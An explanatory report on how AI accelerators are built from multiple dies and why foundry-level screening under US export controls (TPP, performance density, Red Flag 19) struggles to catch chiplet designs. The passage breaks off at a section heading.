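# Splitting AI accelerators into chiplets and the limits of die-level screening

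## What are dies, chiplets and packages, and why would anyone count them?

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic behind modern AI, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Data centres use thousands of accelerators to train AI models and run them for users. Most leading accelerators look like one chip but contain several pieces of silicon. Different companies make these pieces in different factories, and the pieces are joined only near the end of production.

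Some governments care about this because they restrict who may have accelerators. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the more powerful ones to China, and researchers have drafted international agreements under which inspectors would keep track of accelerators worldwide. Enforcing such rules requires deciding what to count and where. The factory that makes the silicon is an attractive place to count, but it produces dies, while the restrictions apply to finished accelerators.

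### From design to server

The chain starts with a design company. Nvidia, the best known, owns no chip factories. Its February 2026 annual report describes a strategy of using outside suppliers for wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres with help from specialist firms. *Methodology*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it estimates chip production, lists Broadcom as Google's partner and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. The designer's work ends with a file that describes the circuit layer by layer.

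That file goes to a foundry, a company that makes circuits to other firms' designs (US rules use the term "front-end fabricator"). The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan, which reports in its 2025 annual report that it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year, none sold under its own name. A foundry projects a pattern with light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then adds or etches away a thin layer of material. It repeats these steps until the wafer carries many copies of the same circuit side by side.

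Each generation of this technology is a process node, named in nanometres. The number once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Today the number is better read as a label, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes.

The transistors changed shape along the way. A transistor is a switch, in which a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In the older, planar kind the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar transistor it stands up as a fin, or consists of thin sheets stacked one above another, so that the gate can wrap around more of it and shut off the current more completely. TSMC's 28/22 nm processes are planar and its 16/12 nm processes use fins, while its 2 nm process, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2025,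 uses stacked sheets. US regulators draw their line at about the same place. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, summarises their definition of advanced logic as logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. ("Logic" here means circuits that compute, as opposed to circuits that store data.)

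Once the wafer is complete, technicians touch each copy of the circuit with fine probes to check for manufacturing defects, and a saw then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The probe test does not measure how fast the final product will be, because the product has not been assembled yet.

Some dies are complete processors, while others, called chiplets, are designed to work with other dies in the same package. NIST's *The Vision for the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program* (2023), a US government research plan, describes chiplets as small and only partly functional until they are assembled close together. 3D InCites' *On Definitions and Buzzwords* (2021) quotes David McCann of the Electronics Packaging Society, who cautions that a chiplet is a block of circuitry built to communicate with other blocks, not a type of package.

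A package is the finished component that holds one or more dies. A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. The package protects it from knocks, heat and moisture, brings in power, and carries signals in and out. For most of the industry's history, a package usually held one die, so people could call either one a "chip" without much confusion. When a package holds several dies, a rule that sets a limit "per chip" is ambiguous, because the limit could apply to each die or to the whole package.

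An accelerator's package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the logic dies. HBM consists of stacked memory dies and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The logic and memory are usually joined by a TSMC process called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how this process places the logic and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of wiring, which gives them shorter and denser connections than conventional packaging can. The same process can join several logic dies to one another. NIST says this degree of integration "blurs the line between chip and package".

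TSMC does much of this packaging itself, but a customer can also have its dies sent to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, such as ASE or Amkor. For its production estimates, Epoch AI's *FAQ* assumes a lag of 12 weeks between the use of logic wafers and the sale of the accelerator, and of 8 weeks for packaging and memory. On those figures, the dies exist for about a month before they are packaged into an accelerator.

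Finally, contract manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products, which it typically sells as modules, subsystems or whole racks. One of its rack designs links 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors into a single liquid-cooled machine.

### Who can see what

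The designer is the only one of these companies that knows the whole plan: how fast the circuit should run, how many dies will share a package, and who the intended buyers are. If any of the companies has a reason to lie, it is the designer.

The foundry runs the manufacturing process, so it knows the node and the area of each die, but performance is harder to determine. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes export controls, acknowledges that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file. Even a foundry that may read the file can find it difficult to work out how fast the circuit will be. If another company does the packaging, the foundry also has no direct view of what the die is packaged with. *The AI Diffusion Framework and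 the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer for the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms that foundries had real trouble detecting customers who misstated what their chips could do.

A packaging company is in roughly the opposite position. Its staff can count the dies going into each package and see whether memory goes in beside them, but they did not make the dies and may know little about the circuits. This is why BIS treats the process node as something a foundry can verify alone, and the finished product's transistor count as something the foundry and packager can verify only by talking to each other. The server builder comes last and can switch the accelerator on and measure it, but by then a working accelerator already exists and could be diverted.

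### Why regulators start at the foundry

The main reason to put the check at the foundry, even though it knows little about the end product, is that there are so few foundries. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabrication plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20, and conclude that monitoring them is comparatively easy. BIS makes a similar argument about companies, that only a small number of foundries can make the most capable chips and that these foundries can help check the far larger number of designers and packagers they deal with.

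Treaty designers have built on this. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) group proposed measures for international AI agreements by the problem each is meant to solve. For new chips, they describe a regime that would track every accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building, and halt production at any plant where tracking is impossible. They judge this technically sufficient today because there are so few suppliers, but they do not analyze legal or commercial obstacles.

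Like foundries, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are dominated by a few firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, and advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does close to 90% of it. The logic die differs from both because it comes early in the chain and nothing can replace it, so without one there is no accelerator to package.

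Most advanced logic is not made for AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went largely into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and similar products. The same four firms still take some 80–85% of the supply of CoWoS packaging, so a plant running CoWoS can assume that most of what it handles is for AI. A foundry can't assume this about an advanced wafer, and a government that treated every such wafer as a weapon component would bring the electronics trade to a stop. The foundry therefore has to sort its orders by looking at the die.

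### Limits on the die, the package and the system

Suppose a government restricts any die that can do more than 100 units of work per second (the unit and all the numbers here are invented). A designer orders dies that do 60 units each. The foundry checks them, finds them well under the limit and ships them. A packaging company then mounts four of them in one package with fast connections between them. The resulting accelerator has a peak of 240 units, well over twice the limit, but it can ship to a customer because no die in it exceeds the limit.

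Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 50 units per die, the foundry would stop the 60-unit part, but five 48-unit dies would still add up to 240 units. The lower limit would also catch more ordinary processors that no one wanted to restrict.

A limit of 100 units on the package, by contrast, applies to the total inside the finished component, so the four-die product and a single die of 240 units would both exceed it. However, nobody can apply this limit until they know what is going into the package, and the foundry often does not know.

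The limit can also apply to the installed system, meaning all the accelerators that one operator, building or country has running. If the limit is 10,000 units, 42 of the four-die packages exceed it, however the designer divided the silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten use a threshold of this kind, under which any combination of chips with enough joint computing power must be monitored. The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 included a similar limit for whole countries. According to CSIS, most countries would have had a fixed allocation of around 50,000 accelerators, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Four months later, Nvidia reports, the government announced that it would rescind the rule. Of the three limits, a system limit is the closest to measuring what people worry about, the total computing power in someone's hands. It is also applied furthest from the foundry, and enforcing it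 depends on finding the machines.

Real rules are more complicated than the invented example, because US controls use peak arithmetic speed and speed per area of silicon, and it takes some care to tell whether those figures apply to the die or to the finished product. But regulators do recognise the gap that the example shows. When BIS issued its rule on foundries in January 2025, it described a customer who orders a chip with a transistor count just below the level that would prompt questions, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product above the performance limit.

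Such a customer would be hard to pick out, because designers have good reasons to split their products anyway. McCann notes in 3D InCites that the newest nodes are expensive, that some kinds of circuit gain little from them, and that dies are approaching the largest size a lithography machine can print. An engineer who divides a processor into four for these reasons and a smuggler who does so to get past a foundry's screen could send in the same design file and receive the same dies. The use of the 60-unit die may not even be decided when it leaves the foundry. It is a lawful product for anyone if sold one to a package, but the next die from the same wafer can go into a package of four.

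## Why are leading accelerators already built from several dies?

Designers were joining processor dies well before any export rule gave them a reason to. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice at Nvidia to boards of the Kepler (2012) and Maxwell (2015) generations. (Most AI accelerators descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs.) Those boards connected their dies through a fairly slow switch on the circuit board. AMD's MI200 family put two identical dies into one package in 2021, a year before the first US limits on accelerators and more than three years before the rule on foundries. AMD explains in a white paper on the next generation that this meant "using more silicon than would be feasible with a single die".

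McCann's two reasons are that lithography machines limit the size of a die and that some circuits gain little from the newest nodes. Engineers add a third, that large dies are more likely to contain a defect.

### The largest die a machine can print

A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of a circuit from a mask, also called a reticle, onto a rectangular field of the wafer. It then moves the wafer and exposes the next field. A die normally has to fit inside one field, so the size of the field limits the size of the die. Engineers call this the reticle limit. For the most advanced nodes, foundries use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines made by the Dutch company ASML. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, which is used at the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, gives a maximum field of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm².

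Nvidia has been designing close to that limit for years. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the areas of the company's large data-centre dies as 815 mm² for Volta, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. All three fill roughly 95% of the field. Because die area could hardly grow, nearly all the increase from 21 billion transistors in Volta to 80 billion in Hopper came from making the transistors smaller.

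The next generation, Blackwell, has 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 mm² of silicon, which no machine could print as one die. It has about 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper. Doubling the area accounts for a factor of about 2, and denser circuits for only about 1.3. Del Sozzo and colleagues also attribute Nvidia's move to several dies to the reticle limit.

The newest lithography machines, called "high-NA" EUV, have a lower limit. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. A wider cone resolves finer features, but the mirrors that achieve this shrink the mask's pattern more in one direction than in the other. As a result, a mask of the usual size exposes a field half as large as before, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page. *High NA EUV stitching* (2024), a conference paper on masks, gives the field's dimensions as 26 by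 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

A chipmaker can still produce a larger die on such a machine by stitching, which means exposing two adjoining fields and lining up the circuits where they meet. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* reports that this slows production and creates a seam where faults are likely. The chipmaker can also make the dies smaller. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, Intel's Phillips named "disaggregation, smaller die and chiplets" as one option when an interviewer asked about the halved field.

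However, high-NA machines cannot explain why the accelerators on sale today use several dies. ASML reports that Intel uses the machines for selected layers of its 18A process and has shipped laptop processors made that way. TSMC, which manufactures for both Nvidia and AMD, said in a joint announcement with ASML that it would start using them in high volume in 2030 (TSMC 2026). The two companies also want to move the industry from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. The larger masks would allow a high-NA machine to pattern a die of today's maximum size in a single exposure. If the schedule holds, designers of very large dies made at TSMC will have to stitch some layers or divide the die for a few years. After that, the size limit will return to about where it is now, which is still too small for a Blackwell in one piece.

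### How defects favour smaller dies

A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and a simple model shows how it depends on size. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another, at an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then has A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, gives the chance that a die has no defect at all:

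yield = exp(−A × D)

If the defect density is 0.1 per square centimetre, an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has 0.8 defects on average, so its yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. A 100 mm² die has 0.1 defects on average and yields about 90%. To obtain 800 mm² of working silicon, the foundry has to process about 1,780 mm² of wafer if it makes one large die, but only about 880 mm² if it makes eight small ones.

The saving depends on testing the dies before assembly. If a packaging company joined eight untested 100 mm² dies, the chance that all eight worked would be 0.905 to the eighth power, or 45%, the same as for a single 800 mm² die. Splitting lets the manufacturer throw away 100 mm² of silicon for each defect instead of 800 mm², but it doesn't reduce the number of defects.

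The advantage is larger on a new process, where defects are more common. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the large die yields 20% and the small one 82%. Designers who want to use a new process early therefore have a reason to keep dies small.

Real yields differ from these figures, partly because defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and more dies have none. A common correction, the negative binomial model with a moderate clustering parameter of 2, raises the yield of the 800 mm² die from 45% to 51%. The figures also leave out the rim of the wafer, where large rectangles waste more space than small ones, and the area that small dies must give up to the circuits that connect them. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, an experimental two-chiplet processor in which the die-to-die link takes up 11% of each chiplet.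 Some packages also fail during assembly, after every die has passed its test.

The most important omission is probably redundancy. An accelerator consists largely of identical blocks, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die. AMD builds 40 compute units into each compute die of its MI300X and turns off two "for yield management". If an 800 mm² die could tolerate any two defects, its yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would rise from 45% to 95%. That is an upper bound, because a defect in a shared part, such as the scheduler that hands out work, can still make the die unusable. Even so, the gap between 45% and 90% overstates what an accelerator maker gains by splitting, which helps explain why Nvidia can keep building dies at the reticle limit.

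### AMD's MI300X

AMD's MI300X, released in 2023, combines twelve logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. Eight of the logic dies are compute dies, which do the arithmetic and are made on TSMC's 5 nm process. They sit in pairs on top of four input/output dies, which TSMC makes on its older 6 nm process. Smith (2024), in *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*, gives a total of 153 billion transistors. Outside estimates put each compute die at roughly 115 mm² and each input/output die at roughly 370 mm², for a total of about 2,400 mm² of logic. This total is nearly three times the reticle limit, but each die is less than half the limit.

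The compute dies hold the compute units, the circuits that schedule their work, and a small, fast cache. The input/output dies hold a much larger shared cache of 256 MB, the connections to the memory stacks, and the links to the outside. Each kind of die can then use the process that suits it. Arithmetic circuits benefit fully from smaller transistors, because more of them fit in the same area and each uses less power. Circuits that drive signals off the die shrink much less because they have to deliver a certain voltage and current, and cache cells have also nearly stopped shrinking in recent processes. Building either of these on the newest process would use expensive wafers for little benefit.

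Separate dies also let AMD change one part of the product without redesigning the others. The MI300A, built for scientific computing, has six compute dies instead of eight and uses the freed space for three general-purpose processor dies. The foundry makes the same kind of compute die for both products, although the finished MI300A has 25% less accelerator capacity. In the following MI350 series, AMD kept eight compute dies but cut the input/output dies from four to two.

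Such a package works as one processor only if data can move between its dies quickly. Smith gives two bisection bandwidths for the MI300X, 6 and 4.8 terabytes per second. Bisection bandwidth is the total traffic that can cross a line dividing the package in half. Keeping these links inside the package also saves a good deal of power and area, according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. Software normally treats the whole package as a single accelerator, but a customer can divide it into as many as eight independent ones, one for each compute die.

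### Nvidia's Blackwell

Blackwell has two logic dies, each a little over 800 mm². TSMC makes them on 4NP, a version of its 5 nm process customised for Nvidia. The package has 208 billion transistors, or about 104 billion per die. Tirumala and Wong describe it as two reticle-limited GPUs merged into one. Both dies do arithmetic and connect to memory, so Nvidia does not split these jobs between dies as AMD does.

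The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second, counting both directions, across one shared edge. The connection from a Blackwell package to other accelerators carries 1.8 terabytes per second. Two Hopper-sized processors in separate packages would have to exchange data over something like the slower connection, which is much of the reason for putting them in one package.

Nvidia added a second large die to Blackwell because it had run out of room on the first. Its engineers still prefer to keep as much as possible on each die. Tirumala and Wong say they build to the reticle limit because communication within a GPU is denser, faster and more energy-efficient than communication outside it. Better yield cannot have been the motive for the split, since Blackwell's dies are each about as large as Hopper's single die. Smaller dies do generally yield better, as Del Sozzo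 and colleagues say, but designs like AMD's get that benefit.

### Few large dies or many small ones

The 2026 products continue both approaches. Nvidia's Rubin again has two large compute dies, now made on TSMC's 3 nm process, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a total of 336 billion transistors. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports that both compute dies are close to the reticle limit and that Rubin also has two dedicated input/output dies, so Nvidia has begun to separate functions too.

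AMD's counterpart is the MI455X, with 320 billion transistors. AMD uses TSMC's 2 nm process for the chip's eight compute dies and a 3 nm process for the other four. Two of those four handle input and output. The other two, called fabric-and-cache dies, hold 192 MB of cache, of a kind that earlier generations kept on the compute dies. AMD has thus moved even more of the processor off the newest process.

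The table sets these two beside slightly earlier products from Google, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out the memory stacks.

| Maker | Accelerator | Year | Main logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | 2026 | 2 compute dies near the reticle limit, 2 input/output dies |
| AMD | Instinct MI455X | 2026 | 8 compute dies, 2 fabric-and-cache dies, 2 input/output dies |
| Google | Ironwood | 2025 | 2 compute dies |
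| Amazon | Trainium2 | 2024 | 2 compute dies |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2 compute dies |

Leading accelerators usually have two compute dies, with AMD the exception. Packaging may be part of why the others have not used more. Nvidia had planned a Rubin Ultra with four large compute dies and sixteen memory stacks in one package. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reported in June that the company had dropped it over manufacturing concerns. 龙 (2026), in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, relays an industry account that, with four dies in a square, the base of the package warped and the dies could not make full contact with it. Nvidia had not commented on the reports.

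A foundry that screens dies one at a time could easily catch the two-die products, because each half is as large as a die can be. Each of Blackwell's two dies has 104 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in a complete Hopper. Any limit on die size or transistor count strict enough to stop a Hopper would also stop a Blackwell die, even if the foundry did not know the die would be paired with another. The same is true of Rubin.

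Products built from many dies have far fewer transistors per die than Hopper. The MI300X has 153 billion transistors spread over twelve logic dies, an average of about 13 billion each, which is in the range of a phone processor. The average is only a rough guide because the dies are not all alike, but every one of them would fall below a per-die limit low enough to cover Hopper. The MI455X averages about 27 billion per die, a third of Hopper's count, although the whole package has four times as many transistors as Hopper.

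A designer's past work does not predict which pattern it will choose next. AMD's MI250X, the top model of the MI200 family, had two large compute dies. The next generation had eight, each with fewer than half as many compute units as one of the earlier dies, and the whole accelerator had about 40% more units than the MI250X.

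## Do US performance limits apply to each die or to the finished product?

The US limits apply to an "integrated circuit", a term BIS uses for both a bare die and a package with several dies. Exporters must add up the performance of dies that share a package, so AMD cannot get under the main limit just by using eight small compute dies where Nvidia uses two large ones. It is less clear whether exporters must also add up the performance of separate packages on the same circuit board.

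### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The definition dates from October 2023 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a processing unit can do per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in multiplying grids of numbers. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied.

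A chip that can do 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. A chip that can do 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Many accelerators run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their scores at different lengths are about the same, and the highest one counts if they differ.

BIS uses the theoretical peak and assumes that this is the highest speed the maker advertises, with one exception. Some chips can skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero, and makers often quote a higher speed for these "sparse" calculations. BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut. Anyone with a data sheet can therefore work out a chip's TPP. TPP measures only arithmetic, so faster memory or a faster link to the next chip doesn't change it.

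The second measure relates TPP to the amount of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ area, in mm², of all logic dies with non-planar transistors

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Newer designs and manufacturing processes let a chip perform more operations per square millimetre, usually with less energy per operation.

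The 2023 rule combines the two measures in category 3A090, which has a stricter part, .a, and a more lenient part, .b:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row. Under the 2023 rule, exporting a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. For a chip in 3A090.b, the exporter could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the government objected. Neither part covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, an exemption that mainly benefits gaming processors.

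### Why density replaced bandwidth

The first version of 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced in October 2022, had no density test. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits, one on arithmetic speed, equivalent to a TPP of about 4,800, and one on the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing the connections while keeping the arithmetic speed. CSET reports that Nvidia legally designed its chips for the Chinese market to stay below the connection limit.

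BIS concluded that some chips not covered by the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it restricted. In October 2023 it dropped the bandwidth test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and added a density test for chips with lower TPP. The stated aim was to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one.

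Suppose a chip has a TPP of 8,000 and 800 mm² of silicon, for a density of 10. Its maker divides the design into four chips and sells them separately. Each has a TPP of 2,000, well under 4,800, but with only 200 mm² of silicon, its density is still 10. All four fall under 3A090.a. Dividing a uniform design reduces performance and area in the same proportion, so a density limit can cover smaller pieces that a limit on performance alone would not.

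The density test catches smaller chips only down to a TPP of 1,600. If the maker divides the same design into eight chips, each has a TPP of 1,000 and falls outside 3A090, whatever its density. CSET thinks even a limit of 1,600 would have been too broad without the density and data-centre tests, because it would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also presents the density test as a way to reach small chips that are as efficient as the best large ones.

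The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has amended these rules several times since, beginning in April 2024 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). In January 2025 it revised 3A090.a and added a note requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that advanced logic chips fall under that entry. BIS corrected the entry a month later. The rules still used TPP to measure performance in August 2026, when the licence application rules reproduced by CustomsMobile required applicants to state it.

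### Several dies in one package

The definitions allow for an integrated circuit with several dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up TPP over every processing unit, without requiring the units to be on the same piece of silicon, and the density formula refers to logic dies in the plural. In published answers, BIS (2023) also applied the term "integrated circuit" to a single chiplet. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's summary of those answers, explains that the area in the density formula includes every logic chiplet in the package that has non-planar transistors. Dividing the performance of one die by the area of all of them would make little sense, so the TPP in the formula must also be that of the whole package.

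CSET also concludes that a manufacturer cannot avoid the licence requirement by packaging together chiplets that are each below the limits, and adds that the controls have worked this way since October 2022. BIS worries about customers who order small dies and have them packaged elsewhere, a concern that makes sense only if the package has its own score. The law is settled on this point, so if the eight 1,000-TPP pieces of the invented chip go into one package, the package has a TPP of 8,000 and falls under 3A090.a.

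Each die is still a 1,000-TPP part when it leaves the foundry, though, and a die sent to a packaging plant in China crosses the border before there is a package to measure. BIS added the January 2025 presumption largely because of this gap.

CSET points out that a package with only one die may also have a lower TPP than the bare die, because manufacturers often disable part of a chip during testing and packaging. If a die has 40 identical compute units and a TPP of 5,000, disabling two units lowers its TPP to 4,750, which is below the main limit. A foundry that applied the package limits to bare dies would therefore miss some dies whose finished products exceed the limits and flag others whose finished products don't.

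### Several packages on one circuit board

CSET goes further, arguing that exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. On this reading, eight separately packaged 1,000-TPP chips on one board would count as 8,000 TPP, just as they would in one package. It reasons that the export regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages bonded to a common board.

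That is hard to reconcile with 4A090, the companion category for computers, electronic assemblies and components. A circuit board with chips on it would normally be an electronic assembly. The category applies to products "containing integrated circuits, any of which meets or exceeds the limit in 3A090.a". Read in the ordinary way, this means checking each chip separately, and the board falls under 4A090 if at least one chip meets or exceeds the limit. The eight 1,000-TPP chips would all be under it. If a board full of chips were itself an integrated circuit, it would belong in 3A090, and there would be much less need for a category of assemblies that contain such circuits.

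BIS has specific wording for limits that add up the performance of several processors. Adjusted peak performance, another measure in the same control list, is meant for whole computers, and one of the software entries that uses it mentions assemblies that combine processors so that the performance "of the aggregation" exceeds a limit. 4A090 has no similar phrase. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked how the two kinds of limit were related, BIS replied that adjusted peak performance describes several chips in aggregate, while 3A090 and 4A090 depend on "the performance of a single chip".

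BIS's other answers mostly support the same reading. Another commenter objected that 4A090 would catch a civilian product containing even one 3A090 chip. BIS defended this as necessary to stop people from evading the chip limits by building the chips into larger products. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026, updated in June) again refers to 3A090.a chips and to items "containing" them. Under the application rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, applicants do have to give the total TPP of each export item, but they calculate it by adding up the TPP of each integrated circuit, which implies that the item and the circuit are different things. Those rules also cover what goes into an application, not whether the exporter needed to make one.

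CSET could still be right. BIS gave its "single chip" answer to a question about which of two measures to use, and none of its answers deals directly with a board of small chips. Its replies to comments are also not always accurate. In one, BIS states that the revised 3A090 keeps the bandwidth limit, but the entry printed in the same document has none. According to a note to 3A090, the related categories cover products that incorporate a listed chip "or otherwise" reach the limits, which could include a board whose chips reach them only together. The text better supports the chip-by-chip reading, but an exporter whose board would exceed the limits in total would be wise to ask BIS for a formal classification.

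A decision in CSET's favour would still leave a gap. Performance would be added up only across chips on the same board, so a designer could spread the same eight chips over several boards in one server.

### Lowering the density with extra silicon

Density is performance divided by area, so a designer can lower it by adding silicon that counts towards the area. This does not help a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which falls under 3A090.a at any density. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 stays out of 3A090.a if it has more than about 811 mm² of non-planar logic (4,800 ÷ 5.92), which fits on a single die. To stay out of 3A090.b as well, it needs more than 3,000 mm² (4,800 ÷ 1.6), which four dies near the reticle limit would provide. With a TPP just under 2,400, about 750 mm² is enough to avoid both.

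Exporters should count the entire area of a non-planar logic die, whatever circuits are on it, including caches. CSET reports that Thea Rozman Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official, confirmed this at a briefing in November 2023. A designer can therefore lower the performance density by enlarging the die and filling the extra space with cache, which may also make the chip faster in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its published answers that when logic dies are stacked, the area of every level counts. The area of high-bandwidth memory does not count, so adding more of it does not lower the density.

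Moving a die to an older process can raise a product's performance density, because only dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. Outside estimates put the compute dies in AMD's MI300X at about 920 mm² and the input/output dies at about 1,480 mm². All of them have non-planar transistors, so all 2,400 mm² would count. If AMD moved the input/output dies to an old planar process, only the 920 mm² would count, and the density would be 2.6 times as high with the same computing performance. The MI300X itself is too powerful for this to matter, but a designer working below the 4,800 performance threshold has a reason to use a newer process for the supporting dies than their circuits require.

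Outsiders cannot always check the result. CSET reviewed more than 100 chips to see which ones the 2023 rule covered, but it could not calculate the performance density of some because it could not find their die area.

Chips that comply with the limits can also be better at some AI work than chips that do not. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) estimates how well a wide range of compliant designs would run large language models. In the first phase of running such a model, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In the second, decoding, it produces the answer one piece at a time and fetches much of the model from memory for each piece. The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip in prefill and 27% faster in decoding.

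The larger gain in decoding is expected, because TPP limits arithmetic and decoding depends heavily on memory speed. These figures are estimates for designs, not measurements of manufactured chips, and they concern running models, whereas BIS wrote the 2023 limits mainly with training in mind. They do show that a chip's TPP is a poor guide to how fast it will run a language model. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest adding limits on particular features of a chip's architecture. In their tests, a combined measure narrowed the spread of possible performance by a factor of up to 42.4, compared with theoretical arithmetic speed alone. They also propose using such features, instead of marketing, to distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips. Some of the features that matter most for decoding, including memory speed, depend on what goes into the package beside the logic dies, so a foundry would find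 them as hard to check as TPP.

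## How is a foundry meant to know what a die will become?

The performance limits apply to the finished package, so a foundry that ships bare dies needs another way to tell which ones will go into a restricted accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first offered one in October 2023, a warning sign called Red Flag 19.

In US export law, a red flag is a sign that a sale may break the rules. A company that notices one has to look into the order, for example by asking who will use the product and in which country. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to assume that a licence was probably necessary if a product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer claimed about its speed.

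The flag fairly described the leading accelerators of 2023, such as Nvidia's Hopper, which has 80 billion transistors on one die and high-bandwidth memory beside it. It was much less useful for products with several dies. Two dies with 49 billion transistors each would make a package with 98 billion, more than a Hopper, yet neither die would reach the flag's transistor threshold. Designers can also stay well below the threshold, since the twelve logic dies in AMD's MI300X average only about 13 billion transistors each. The memory test was also hard to apply, because a foundry that sends its dies elsewhere for packaging never sees the memory.

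In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the export controls' performance limits, and that its 50-billion-transistor red flag did not help foundries check what customers said about such chips. In BIS's example, a customer keeps a die just below that figure and then has another firm package it. BIS had already seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and a few months earlier TSMC-made dies had turned up in a Huawei accelerator.

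### From a warning sign to a presumption

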